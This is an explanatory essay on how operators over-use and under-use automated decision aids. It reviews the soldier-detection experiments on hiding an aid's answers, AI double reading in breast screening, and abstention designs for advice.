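# Hiding an automated aid's decisions from its operator: why it is hard outside the laboratory, and how to design feedback for human–machine teams

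## Decision aids and how people over-use and under-use them

A decision aid gives a person, called the operator, an answer or a warning about a case the operator must decide. The aid may be a simple alarm or a large machine-learning model, as long as the operator makes or confirms the final decision. An autopilot is a different kind of automation because it flies the aircraft once the pilot has switched it on, but much of the research on how people use automation covers both kinds.

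Hospitals, airports and armies use decision aids. In breast screening, software examines a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and marks suspicious areas or proposes a category, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists two other uses for such software, replacing one of the two radiologists who read each image and sorting the images by expected cancer risk. Of the three uses, assisting the radiologist involves the most interaction, as the radiologist sees the software's answer before giving their own. At an airport, software attached to a baggage scanner outlines shapes that could be a weapon or an explosive, and a screener decides whether to open the bag. On a battlefield, a system that identifies friendly troops sends a coded signal, and friendly equipment replies automatically. A soldier who gets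 no reply still has to decide whether the figure ahead is an enemy or a friend with a broken transmitter.

All of these aids make two kinds of mistake: false alarms, where the aid flags something harmless, and misses, where it fails to flag something that matters. Operators working alone make the same kinds of mistake. Whether an operator does better with an aid than without one therefore depends on how the operator uses it, as well as on how accurate it is.

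### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley defined the usual terms in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions, and disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. For decision aids, misuse can be defined slightly more precisely as relying on an aid when one would do better without it, and disuse as failing to rely on an aid when it would improve the results.

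*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of over-use and under-use from outside the laboratory. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

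False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore the base rate, meaning how often the thing to be detected occurs. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a textbook example in which 1% of screened women have breast cancer, and the test catches 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, an aid with the same accuracy would flag 8 of the 10 who have cancer and 99 of the 990 who do not, so only about 7% of its warnings would be true. An operator who learned to ignore the warnings would be right about 99 of the 107 but would miss the 8 cancers the aid detected.

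Between misuse and disuse lies appropriate reliance: following the aid where that improves the result and not following it where it does not.

### Four cases, and why the first answer matters

To measure over-use and under-use, researchers compare the operator's initial answer, given before seeing the aid's, with the operator's final decision. The initial answer and the aid's answer can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

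| Operator's first answer | Aid's answer | Operator keeps the first answer | Operator switches to the aid's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Same answer, so no reliance to score | Same answer, so no reliance to score |
| Right | Wrong | Appropriate reliance | Misuse |
| Wrong | Right | Disuse | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong either way | Wrong either way |

Only the two middle rows can be used to measure reliance. As von Felten and colleagues point out, when the first answer and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the operator relied on the aid or already held the same view. They summarise the middle rows with two proportions. The first is how often the operator stood firm when the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and the second is how often the operator switched when the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Both would be 1 for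 a perfect operator.

Suppose that, out of 100 yes-or-no cases, an operator and an aid are both right in 60, only the operator is right in 15, only the aid is right in 20, and neither is right in 5. The operator alone scores 75 and the aid alone scores 80. If the operator keeps their own answer in 9 of the 15 cases (a proportion of 0.6) and switches to the aid's answer in 15 of the 20 (0.75), the final score is 60 + 9 + 15 = 84, higher than either scores alone. The operator still loses 6 cases to misuse, by switching to the aid's wrong answer, and 5 to disuse, by rejecting its right one. The best possible score is 95, because no way of relying on the aid can correct the 5 cases that both got wrong.

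Take away the first answers and most of this disappears. A hospital that stores only the final report knows that the radiologist and the software both chose the same category. It does not know whether the software changed the radiologist's mind. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 of them had people answer first, see the advice and then answer again. Ten of the 22 nevertheless used an older way of scoring that looks only at the advice and the final decision. On that scoring, an operator who was wrong from the start and then saw the aid agree counts as over-reliant, although the aid may have changed nothing. (Twenty of the 22 also tested lay people or crowd workers, which is a reason for caution in applying their results to professionals.)

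Another problem with the table is that it judges each decision with hindsight. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an aid that is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who follows that aid acts sensibly, but the table counts the decision as misuse on the rare occasion when the aid is wrong. They propose judging the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate when the operator follows the aid in cases where it can be *expected* to do better. That seems the right standard for a single decision. The table is still useful over many cases, because an operator with a sound strategy will have few avoidable losses in the middle rows.

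If operators know only how accurate they and the aid are overall, their best policy is always to follow the more accurate of the two, and the pair can then never outperform its better member. To do better than that, operators must recognise the particular cases in which the aid is likely to fail. Fok and Weld give the example of a photographer who leaves the camera on automatic exposure but overrides it in snow. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation. It measures separately the loss from following too often or too seldom and the loss from failing to tell one kind of case from another.

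### Automation bias

One explanation of misuse is automation bias, which means using an aid's answer as a shortcut instead of looking for and weighing the evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation. It can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion or to overlook something because the aid did not flag it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the following 40 were wrong.

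Inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was correct, but for only 19.8% when it was wrong. The moderately experienced group scored 81.3% with correct suggestions and 24.8% with wrong ones, while the very experienced group scored 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. That group had only 5 members, against 11 in each of the others, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that published the work. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

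These figures do not carry over directly to a working clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the aid was simulated, that the readings did not affect any patient, and that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The researchers also acknowledged, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, that they did not compare the aided readings with readings done without AI. The radiologists might have misread some of the 12 mammograms anyway, and without a first answer, we cannot sort the errors into the four cases.

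*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot experiment on lung cancer in chest X-rays, compares radiologists' errors with and without AI. Without AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of the abnormal cases. When the AI result wrongly indicated no abnormality, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the experimenters presented the result. False positives rose too, from 51.4% without AI to between 80.5% and 86.0% when the AI result wrongly indicated an abnormality. The high false-positive rate without AI shows that operators who agree with a wrong aid would sometimes have made the same error without it.

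An aid that is usually right can improve overall results even if automation bias makes its errors harder to catch. Sánchez also describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised more than 105,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and had 44% less reading to do. Wrong advice from a person may mislead people about as much as wrong advice from a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

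### Trust in the aid and trust in oneself

Automation bias does not explain disuse, so researchers also look at how much the operator trusts the aid. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, roughly the operator's expectation that the aid will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Reliance is a behaviour. The two usually go together, but an operator may trust an aid and have no time to consult it, or distrust it and follow it because they have nothing better. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the aid can do; too much trust may lead to misuse, and too little to disuse.

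Besides trust in the aid, Lee and See list operators' confidence in their own ability among the influences on reliance. A simple account is that people follow the aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and they can misjudge either one. Suppose an operator is right in 70 cases out of 100 and the aid in 80. If the operator judges the aid fairly but believes their own score to be 85, they will keep to their own answers and lose 10 correct decisions in every 100. Accurate information about the aid will not help, because the operator's mistake is about their own ability. In research cited by von Felten and colleagues, people who overestimated their own ability tended to rely too little on AI advice, which fits this account.

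A skilled operator over-uses the aid when they think too highly of it or too little of their own judgement. Someone who overrates both the aid and themselves by the same amount will still choose the better one, because the two mistakes cancel out. An operator who must pick one source of answers for a whole run of cases only needs to know which is more accurate. Misjudging this is an appraisal error, while knowing it and choosing the less accurate source anyway is an intent error. An operator who decides afresh for each case also needs to know where each source tends to go wrong.

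### Ground truth

The obvious remedy for a mistaken estimate is feedback, but all feedback on accuracy depends on ground truth, the correct answer to each case. To tell a screener that they were wrong about 7 of the last 50 bags, somebody has to know what was in all 50. Identifying automation bias also requires ground truth. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors reading breast images, counted an answer as automation bias when it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion instead of the ground-truth category or the reference treatment plan. Without those reference answers, the study could have counted only how often the doctors agreed with the AI. Agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy because operator and aid may agree on a wrong answer, and when they disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show who was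 right.

In a laboratory, ground truth is easy to get because the experimenter chose the cases and knows the answers. Outside the laboratory, the answer may come late, or only for some cases. If a radiologist calls a woman back, a biopsy can settle whether she has cancer, but if she is sent home, a missed cancer may come to light only months or years later.

In the US Army's laboratory experiments on soldier detection around 2000, researchers used three techniques to bring people's reliance on an aid closer to what its accuracy warranted. With permanent hiding, the operator never saw the aid's answers to individual cases. With continuous or cumulative feedback, the operator was shown their own errors and the aid's, either case by case or as totals at the end of a run. With a one-time reliance choice, the operator decided once whether their own answers or the aid's would count.

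## The soldier-detection experiments: what hiding the aid's answers did

Mary Dzindolet, a psychologist at Cameron University, ran the soldier-detection experiments with Hall Beck of Appalachian State University, Linda Pierce of the Army Research Laboratory and others. They were interested in combat identification systems, but their participants were students who only had to say whether a photograph had a soldier in it, a simpler task than telling friend from enemy.

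In the procedure described in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), participants sat at a computer and viewed about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post next to Lawton. About half of the slides contained one camouflaged soldier, who was easy to see in some slides and hard to find in others. The rest showed only terrain. Each slide stayed on the screen for about three quarters of a second. Participants then had as long as they liked to say whether a soldier was present, and they rated their confidence in the answer on a five-point scale. The researchers told them that missing a soldier and reporting one who was not there were equally serious errors.

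The aid was a "contrast detector", which the instructions described as a computer routine that scanned each photograph for contrasts that might indicate a human being. If a soldier was probably there, the screen showed the word "present" and a red circle. Otherwise, it showed the word "absent" and a green circle. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explaining automated systems to their users, describes the detector as hypothetical. The researchers set its error rate, so they could give some participants a good aid and others a poor one for the same task.

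### When the aid answered first

In the version most like an ordinary warning system, participants saw the detector's answer before giving their own. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001) reports the results for 91 students who viewed 226 slides, some of whom had an aid. The researchers randomly assigned these students an aid that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time and told them early on how accurate it was.

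The researchers measured misuse as the probability that a participant answered wrongly when the aid was wrong, and disuse as the same probability when the aid was right. Misuse was .27 and disuse was .13, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers calculated these figures using signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how ready the person is to say yes, so the figures are not simple shares of wrong answers. On their measure, 0 is perfect and .5 is guessing. A rate of .27 means that a participant given one slide with a soldier and one without would have judged the empty slide more likely to contain a soldier about 27% of the time.

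The aid's accuracy made no difference to this pattern. Participants were more likely to err when the aid was wrong than when it was right, whether they had the 60% aid or the 90% aid. This casts some doubt on the usual engineering assumption that a better aid makes a better team, but the evidence is fairly thin. The published statistics imply that about 68 of the 91 students worked with an aid, or about 23 at each level of accuracy, and a comparison of groups that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

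A higher rate of misuse also does not mean that most of the mistakes came from misuse. Suppose we treat the two figures as plain error rates and apply them to 200 slides. With the 60% aid, a participant would make about 22 errors on the 80 slides the aid got wrong and 16 on the 120 it got right. With the 90% aid, the same rates give about 5 errors on 20 slides and 23 on the other 180. That participant would make 28 or 29 errors where the aid alone makes 20, and would have done better to copy it every time. The calculation is rough, because the published rates are averages over the three aids. Still, it suggests that the students with the best aid lost more by doubting it than by believing it. (As in the mammogram experiment, nobody recorded a first answer, so some of these errors might have happened without the aid.)

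### When the participant answered first

The researchers attributed the misuse to automation bias. If participants were using the detector's answer as a shortcut, they should stop doing so once they had to answer before seeing it. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues tested this delayed display in experiments with nearly 275 Cameron University students, published in 2002. The slides and confidence ratings were the same as before, but the detector's answer appeared only after the participant had given both an answer and a rating.

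After the last of the 200 slides, the researchers told some participants how many errors they and the aid had made. Each participant then made a one-time choice to rely on either their own decisions or the aid's in ten randomly chosen trials. Each correct decision in those trials would earn them a 50-cent coupon for the student cafeteria. They also had to justify their choice in writing.

Instead of relying on the aid too much (misuse), participants relied on it too little (disuse). Of those who had just learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own decisions. Dzindolet and colleagues also describe a 1999 poster by Moes and others, in which 67% of college students ignored an aid after hearing that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

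The design ruled out automation bias and laziness as explanations for the choice. Automation bias could not affect answers that participants had already given. Relying on themselves also took exactly as much effort as relying on the aid. That left their opinions of the aid and of themselves, and whatever else they thought was at stake, as possible explanations.

Very little money was at stake. If a participant made 40 errors in 200 trials and the aid made 20, the participant could expect 8 correct decisions in ten trials and the aid 9, so choosing oneself cost about 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Many people might give up that much for the satisfaction of being judged on their own work, and some of the written justifications suggest this. Something like a moral obligation to rely on oneself appeared in the justifications of 9 participants (17%) whose aid was automated and 24 (44%) whose "aid"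 was the answers of an earlier participant. One student thought it fairer for the coupons to depend on their own performance.

Other students had learned that they and the aid made about equally many errors. Of these, 71% justified relying on themselves by saying that the aid would not earn them any more. They were right, but this gave them no reason to prefer themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that these students liked the feeling of control.

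So some participants may have understood the score but still made an intent error, which more information about the aid's accuracy would not necessarily have prevented.

The reversal from misuse to disuse also may not be due only to the timing of the aid's answer, because the first version measured errors slide by slide and the second measured a single choice at the end. Dzindolet and colleagues call the comparison indirect evidence for automation bias, which seems about right.

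### Obvious errors

Some participants said they chose themselves over the aid because they distrusted it. In one experiment, 23% wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. This needs explaining, because people began with a very high opinion of the aid.

Before showing any slides, the researchers warned participants that their aid was not perfect and asked them to estimate how many errors it would make in 200 trials. Participants who expected help from the contrast detector predicted 14.19 errors on average, or nearly 93% accuracy. Those who expected to see a previous participant's answers predicted 46.17 errors, or 77% accuracy. Dzindolet and colleagues call this higher expectation of the machine a bias toward automation. It concerns what people believe about an aid before using it, which distinguishes it from automation bias. Later researchers use the term "perfect automation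 schema" for both the belief that automated systems hardly ever fail and the sharp loss of trust when one does.

An aid can easily disappoint a participant who expects it to make 14 errors. If the participant makes 46 errors, an aid that makes half as many still makes 23. It performs much better than the participant but makes nine more errors than the participant expected.

How participants discovered the aid's errors also mattered. An obvious error is one the aid makes on a case the operator finds easy. If a soldier stands in plain view and the word "absent" appears, the participant knows without feedback that the aid is wrong, and may reasonably wonder how a detector that misses this soldier could find a hidden one. But on a hard slide, where the participant saw only bushes and the detector answers "present", the participant cannot tell which of them is wrong.

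A participant might make 40 errors, all on hard slides, while the aid makes 20, with 10 on hard slides and 10 on easy ones. The participant would be certain of the aid's 10 errors on easy slides but of none of their own. Based on what they saw, they made 10 fewer errors than the aid, but they actually made 20 more.

A good aid can make mistakes on slides that a person finds easy, because people and machines can find different slides difficult. A detector that relies on contrast might miss a soldier whom a person would recognise by shape, yet find one whose uniform differs only slightly from the grass behind it. This difference helps the team, because the person and the aid can each catch what the other overlooks. It also creates a problem for trust, because the participant is sure to notice when the aid fails on an easy slide.

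*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports results that fit this explanation. In three studies with Cameron University students and the same kind of slides, participants at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. These results show that visible errors reduce trust, but they do not by themselves show that *easy* errors cause most of the loss.

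*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) later tested something close to that. It tracked how trust changed from moment to moment as 75 participants did a recognition task with an automated aid. Trust fell more when the aid failed on an item the participant had got right alone than when both had failed, but the difference was marginal. This gives the obvious-error idea limited support, and the test is a rough one because an item that a participant gets right is not necessarily easy.

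However, people do not always abandon a machine after seeing it fail. Dzindolet and colleagues discuss experiments by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could operate each of three subsystems by hand or leave it to automation, and one subsystem failed from time to time. Once they had assigned a subsystem to manual or automatic control, they rarely changed the assignment during that session, even after a failure. Their ratings of the automation's ability compared with their own did predict their use of it. To make people stop using a machine, then, a failure has to change that comparison, and an obvious error may do so better than most because the operator has just got the same case right.

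### Continuous feedback with the answers out of sight

If disuse comes from how people compare the aid's performance with their own, accurate feedback should reduce it. It did so somewhat. An experiment from 2000 with the same slides found less disuse when participants learned of the detector's better performance after each trial, at the end of the 200 trials, or both. But the coupon experiments had already shown that many people, after watching the aid make mistakes over 200 slides and then hearing the totals, still choose their own answers over the aid's.

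Study 2 of the 2003 paper combined feedback with hiding the aid's answers. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* describes the main features of the design used in these studies. The aid made either half or twice as many errors as participants in the first study had made. Some participants saw the aid's answer after reaching their own. Participants rated their trust in the aid and their confidence in it and in themselves after the instructions and again after the slides, and they explained their ratings.

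Dzindolet and colleagues found that participants relied on the aid appropriately only when they could not see its answers and received continuous feedback showing that it performed better than they did.

Hiding the aid's answers would not be enough on its own either, because a person who sees neither the answers nor the aid's score has only their initial belief to go on. That belief favours the aid, but it is a guess, and it would be just as favourable if the aid were poor. The feedback told participants whether they or the aid was more accurate, and hiding the answers kept the aid's blunders from weakening the effect of that information.

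It is less clear how hiding the answers did this. The task had only two possible answers, so feedback after a slide could reveal the hidden one. An attentive participant who plainly saw a soldier, and then learned that they were right and the aid was wrong, could work out that the aid had answered "absent" and made an obvious error. If participants received feedback like this, hiding the answers cannot have kept them wholly unaware of such errors, but it may have worked by making the errors less vivid. Being told that the aid was wrong on the last slide probably has less effect than seeing the word "absent" when one has just seen a soldier, especially if most of the next twenty notes are in the aid's favour. A running total would conceal more, because it does not show which slides the aid got wrong.

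The result also concerns only all-or-nothing reliance. Participants who never saw the aid's answers could not follow it on one slide and overrule it on the next. They could only choose whether to let its answers replace their own. Like any operator who knows only the overall scores, they could do no better than pick the more accurate source. The aid was worth having because it could find soldiers that people miss, but participants could benefit from that only by handing over the whole task, which also meant accepting the aid's errors on slides they would have got right.

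This was not a drawback for the experiment. The researchers wanted to know whether people could come to rely on a superior aid as much as its accuracy warranted, and participants did so under these conditions.

### What the experimenters supplied

Several features of the laboratory made the result possible. The most basic was ground truth. The researchers knew which slides contained a soldier, so they could immediately mark every answer from both the participant and the aid. Both also judged the same slides, so the comparison was fair because neither had easier ones.

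The aid was also stable. Its errors were built into the experiment, so no change of season, camera or camouflage made it better or worse. Its score over the first hundred slides was therefore a good guide to the next hundred. Older experiments by Parasuraman and others, which Dzindolet and colleagues review, show that stability also affects people's behaviour. Participants in a flight simulator did two tasks by hand while an automated system did a third, monitoring task. Those whose system stayed at 87.5% accuracy relied on it too much, as did those whose system stayed at 56.25%. Those whose system switched between the two levels every ten minutes relied on it appropriately, perhaps because the changes kept them alert. An average score would have misled them throughout the session, because it would have been too low for one ten-minute period and too high for the next.

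The researchers also knew that the aid was better than the participants, because they had designed it that way. The feedback ("this aid makes half as many errors as you do") was therefore good advice. With an inferior aid, the right choice is to rely on oneself, and most participants in the coupon experiments did that however good their aid was. A stubborn participant and a well-informed one make the same choice with an inferior aid, so the feedback can be properly tested only with a superior one. An organisation that doesn't yet know whether its aid is superior can't give such feedback.

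Participants saw each slide only briefly, but they could take as long as they needed to answer and had nothing else to do. In one of the flight-simulator studies, participants over-relied on the automation when they also had two other tasks to do by hand, but not when watching the automated task was their only job. Dzindolet and colleagues expected fatigue and boredom to have a similar effect, since both make it take more effort to do the work oneself. None of these effects could appear in the soldier-detection experiments, where students did a single task in one sitting.

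Finally, the participants' answers had no consequences beyond a few coupons or some extra course credit. The researchers had declared both kinds of error equally serious, so the total number of errors was a fair measure of performance. On a battlefield, firing at a friend and overlooking an enemy have different consequences, and an aid that makes fewer errors in total may make more of the worse kind. Hiding the aid's answers was also harmless in the experiments, because no one got hurt if a participant missed a soldier the detector had found.

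Dzindolet and colleagues made two predictions about how higher stakes would affect reliance on the aid, and they are hard to reconcile. They argued that people who care a great deal about the outcome will work harder and rely less on the aid, so disuse may be a bigger problem than misuse in combat. In support, they mentioned interviews with Gulf War soldiers who had turned off their automated systems. But they also predicted that larger rewards and penalties in the coupon experiments would have reduced disuse. Either prediction could be true, because a person with more to lose has more reason to pick the better source and also more reason to want control. None of the experiments could settle the question, because the researchers had never varied the consequences. They asked for tests in more combat-like environments, or at least for experiments with higher stakes.

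## Hiding the aid's answers for good: the argument that it fails in the field

In the 2003 soldier-detection study, students relied appropriately on a superior aid when they could not see its answers and kept learning that it made fewer errors than they did. A hospital or an army unit might want to copy that arrangement. The argument that it would fail there has five premises:

1. If the operator never sees the aid's answers, they affect a case only when the organisation adopts them wholesale or has someone else combine them with the operator's.
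2. Organisations buy aids for an answer on the case at hand, often while there is still time to act on it.
3. Hiding only the aid's errors would require knowing the truth already.
4. Operators learn of the errors anyway, from outcomes and from colleagues.
5. An operator who cannot see the errors cannot notice that the aid has got worse.

The argument holds when an aid's answers are permanently hidden from the only person who decides the case. It is much weaker when they are hidden from one of several people or for a limited time, and hospitals and courts have done both.

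### Three kinds of hiding

Suppose software marks a suspicious mass on a mammogram. With permanent hiding, the radiologist never learns about the mark, although they may hear at the end of the month how often the software was right. With delayed display, the radiologist sees the mark after recording their own reading and can still change their mind. With only the source hidden, the radiologist sees a box around the mass from the start but does not know whether a colleague or the software drew it.

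"Blinding" can refer to any of these, so they are easy to confuse. Most countries outside the United States have two people read each mammogram, and *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* notes that the second reader may or may not be blinded to the first reader's decision. Blinding in that sense hides an answer, whereas Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, hid only the answer's source.

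Their study in Strasbourg used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either a radiologist or a commercial AI system made the first reading. Four other radiologists then reviewed every case, always with the first reader's marks on the screen. The researchers drew all the marks as identical boxes and decided at random whether to tell the second reader where they came from. Telling them raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error, from 13.6% to 19.1%. Second readers were also more critical of the AI than of their colleagues. With the correctness of the first reading held equal, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had made the first reading.

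The second readers had seen a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures, which gave them a reason to check certain marks more carefully, but only when they knew the marks came from the AI. They still dismissed about as many cancers that the AI had marked correctly when they knew the source (7) as when they did not (6). Final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms than the radiologists did and the second readers did not correct many of them. The readers may have been more alert than usual because the sample contained so many cancers, so the difference between the two conditions is more reliable than the percentages.

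The Strasbourg experiment does not test permanent hiding, because every second reader saw every mark.

### Someone has to use the answer

If neither the radiologist nor anyone else ever sees the software's marks, the hospital gains nothing by running the software. It could instead accept the software's reading as the diagnosis, much as participants in the soldier-detection experiments could let the aid's answers count in place of their own, but then the software would replace the radiologist.

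The alternative is to have somebody else combine the two answers, and screening programmes already have a procedure for this. In independent double reading, two readers judge each image separately, and a third person or a panel arbitrates if they disagree. Software can replace one of the readers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, lists this as one of three ways to add AI to double reading. The other two are to use the AI to determine how many people read an image, and to have it mark up images for the people who decide. When the AI is an independent reader, its answer counts towards the result, but the human reader need not see it.

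Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this procedure in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI system judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers simulated the procedure instead of running it live. They took ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, and worked out what every possible pair of people would have decided. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

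The two methods differ in how they settle disagreements. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person was wrong, and in about 13 the person was right and the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice switched to it only 34% of the time, while tiebreakers sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers sided against the AI 47% of the time. At these rates, people with advice settle 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements correctly, and tiebreakers settle 21.

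Always siding with the AI would also settle 21 of the 34 correctly. On these averages, then, the tiebreaker only makes the team as accurate as the AI alone, although results varied between datasets and the team did better than the AI in some. The advantage over handing the task to the AI is that at least one person has independently reached every final decision. This requires a second person's time in between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the task.

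The procedure also does badly when the AI is wrong. In those cases, tiebreakers agreed with the AI more than half the time, because people tend to make the same mistakes it does. Someone who forms their own view before seeing the AI's wrong answer is more likely to resist it, if only because people rarely change their minds.

The workload looks better where two people already read every image. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye, which three specialists had labelled without seeing the AI's output. Replacing one of the first two readers with the AI cut the number of human readings per image from 2.00–2.10 to 1.02–1.11. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

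Arbitration removed most of the AI's false alarms but often left its misses in place. For age-related macular degeneration, the disease on which the specialists agreed least, it corrected between 64% and 94% of the false alarms and between 3% and 30% of the misses, depending on which specialists took part. A miss is corrected only if both the first human reader and the arbitrator spot the disease. The combination of AI and specialists was still no worse overall than two human readers, because the AI also caught disease that the specialists missed. The combination found between 84.2% and 95.0% of the cases of macular degeneration, compared with 84.5% for the specialists alone.

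In both of these studies, the "arbitrator" was an answer someone had recorded earlier without seeing anyone else's. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a 2026 study of 50,000 women from two NHS centres, came closer to practice by having 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 cases in their usual way. With AI as the second reader, the programme was no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of 5%. The arbitrators rejected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancer was found later, either between screening rounds or at the next one.

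Hiding the AI's answer from the first reader therefore leaves the arbitrator to decide how far to trust it, and can also give arbitrators more work. Sossavi and colleagues cite ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which AI replaced the second radiologist. The trial halved the number of independent human readings and found about as many cancers, but arbitration rose by 38%.

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a German screening unit still had two people read each mammogram and added AI software that analysed it independently. A consensus conference then reviewed every case that either person found suspicious and every case to which the software gave its highest risk score.

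### Answers that cannot wait

Combining answers afterwards suits screening because a mammogram can wait for a second opinion. Air defence is the hardest case for hiding an aid's answers because operators have no time to get a second opinion on an incoming missile.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a report from the Army Research Laboratory, describe how air defence came to depend on automation. Gun crews once fired at whatever threatened them. Missiles were too expensive to use that way, so commanders had to choose the best unit to fire one or two at each target, and computers began to recommend which unit to use. The Patriot missile system, which the US Army fielded in the early 1980s, has some of this decision-making built into the weapon. In both Gulf wars, it successfully engaged ballistic missiles in fully automatic mode while operators monitored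 it. It also attacked friendly forces an unacceptable number of times, particularly in the second war, because it had misclassified them.

A hidden answer could still affect the decision in two ways, but neither would work here. There is no time to collect two independent judgements and send disagreements to a third person. The team could adopt the system's answers wholesale, which is roughly what automatic mode does, but the operator's remaining job would be to stop the system from firing at a friendly aircraft, and that requires seeing how the system has classified it.

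The same point holds more generally on a ten-level scale of automation that Hawley and colleagues take from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The levels run from a computer that offers no help to one that acts entirely on its own. At the middle levels, the computer suggests an action, waits for the operator's approval or gives the operator a limited time to veto it, all of which require the operator to see the suggestion. Only at the top three levels may the computer leave the operator uninformed, and there it acts without asking. If a computer on this scale hides its answers, then either it is offering no help or the operator has no part in the decision.

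Showing operators the aid's answers does not ensure they will catch its errors. Hawley and colleagues warn that when people move from controlling a system to supervising it, they can lose track of the situation and their skills can decay. Still, an operator who sees a wrong classification has some chance of stopping the engagement.

How far this argument applies depends on how long a case can wait. Baggage screeners and radiologists both have cases waiting, but a radiologist's patient usually goes home and hears the result later. In work like radiology, the argument shows only that someone, possibly an arbitrator, must see the aid's answer before the case is closed. Where one operator has to act within seconds or minutes, it rules out hiding the answer permanently. An organisation that withholds a warning may also be held responsible if someone is hurt.

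### Hiding only the errors

Outside a laboratory, it is impossible to show operators all of an aid's right answers and hide all of its wrong ones. This would be an attractive compromise, because seeing the aid's mistakes damaged operators' trust in the soldier-detection experiments. But it would require a filter that could identify the wrong answers, and if the question were yes-or-no, that filter could reverse them and make the aid perfect.

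A designer can settle for hiding the answers that are *likely* to do harm. The aid then withholds its answer only in chosen cases, which researchers call abstention or selective advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) describes a design in which the expert answers first. The aid then gives or withholds advice based on estimates of how likely its own answer is to be right, how likely the expert is to be right, and how likely the expert is to accept advice that contradicts them. The design also accounts for the time an expert spends reconciling the two answers.

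As a simplified example, suppose the aid disagrees with the expert on a yes-or-no case and has a 60% chance of being right. If the expert always gives way in such cases, they gain a correct decision 60% of the time and lose one 40% of the time, a net gain of 0.2 correct decisions per case. If the expert gives way only half the time, the net gain falls to 0.1. The aid should then stay silent if the time the expert spends considering its advice is worth more than a tenth of a correct decision. If the aid's chance of being right is below 50%, it should stay silent even when the expert has time to spare.

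To make such estimates, a designer needs ground truth for past cases, but not for the current one. Hiding *obvious* errors may require even less information, because the designer would only have to know which kinds of cases operators nearly always get right by themselves. The aid could withhold its answers on those cases. This would hide many of the errors that most damage trust, and it would reduce accuracy only slightly because operators rarely need help with those cases.

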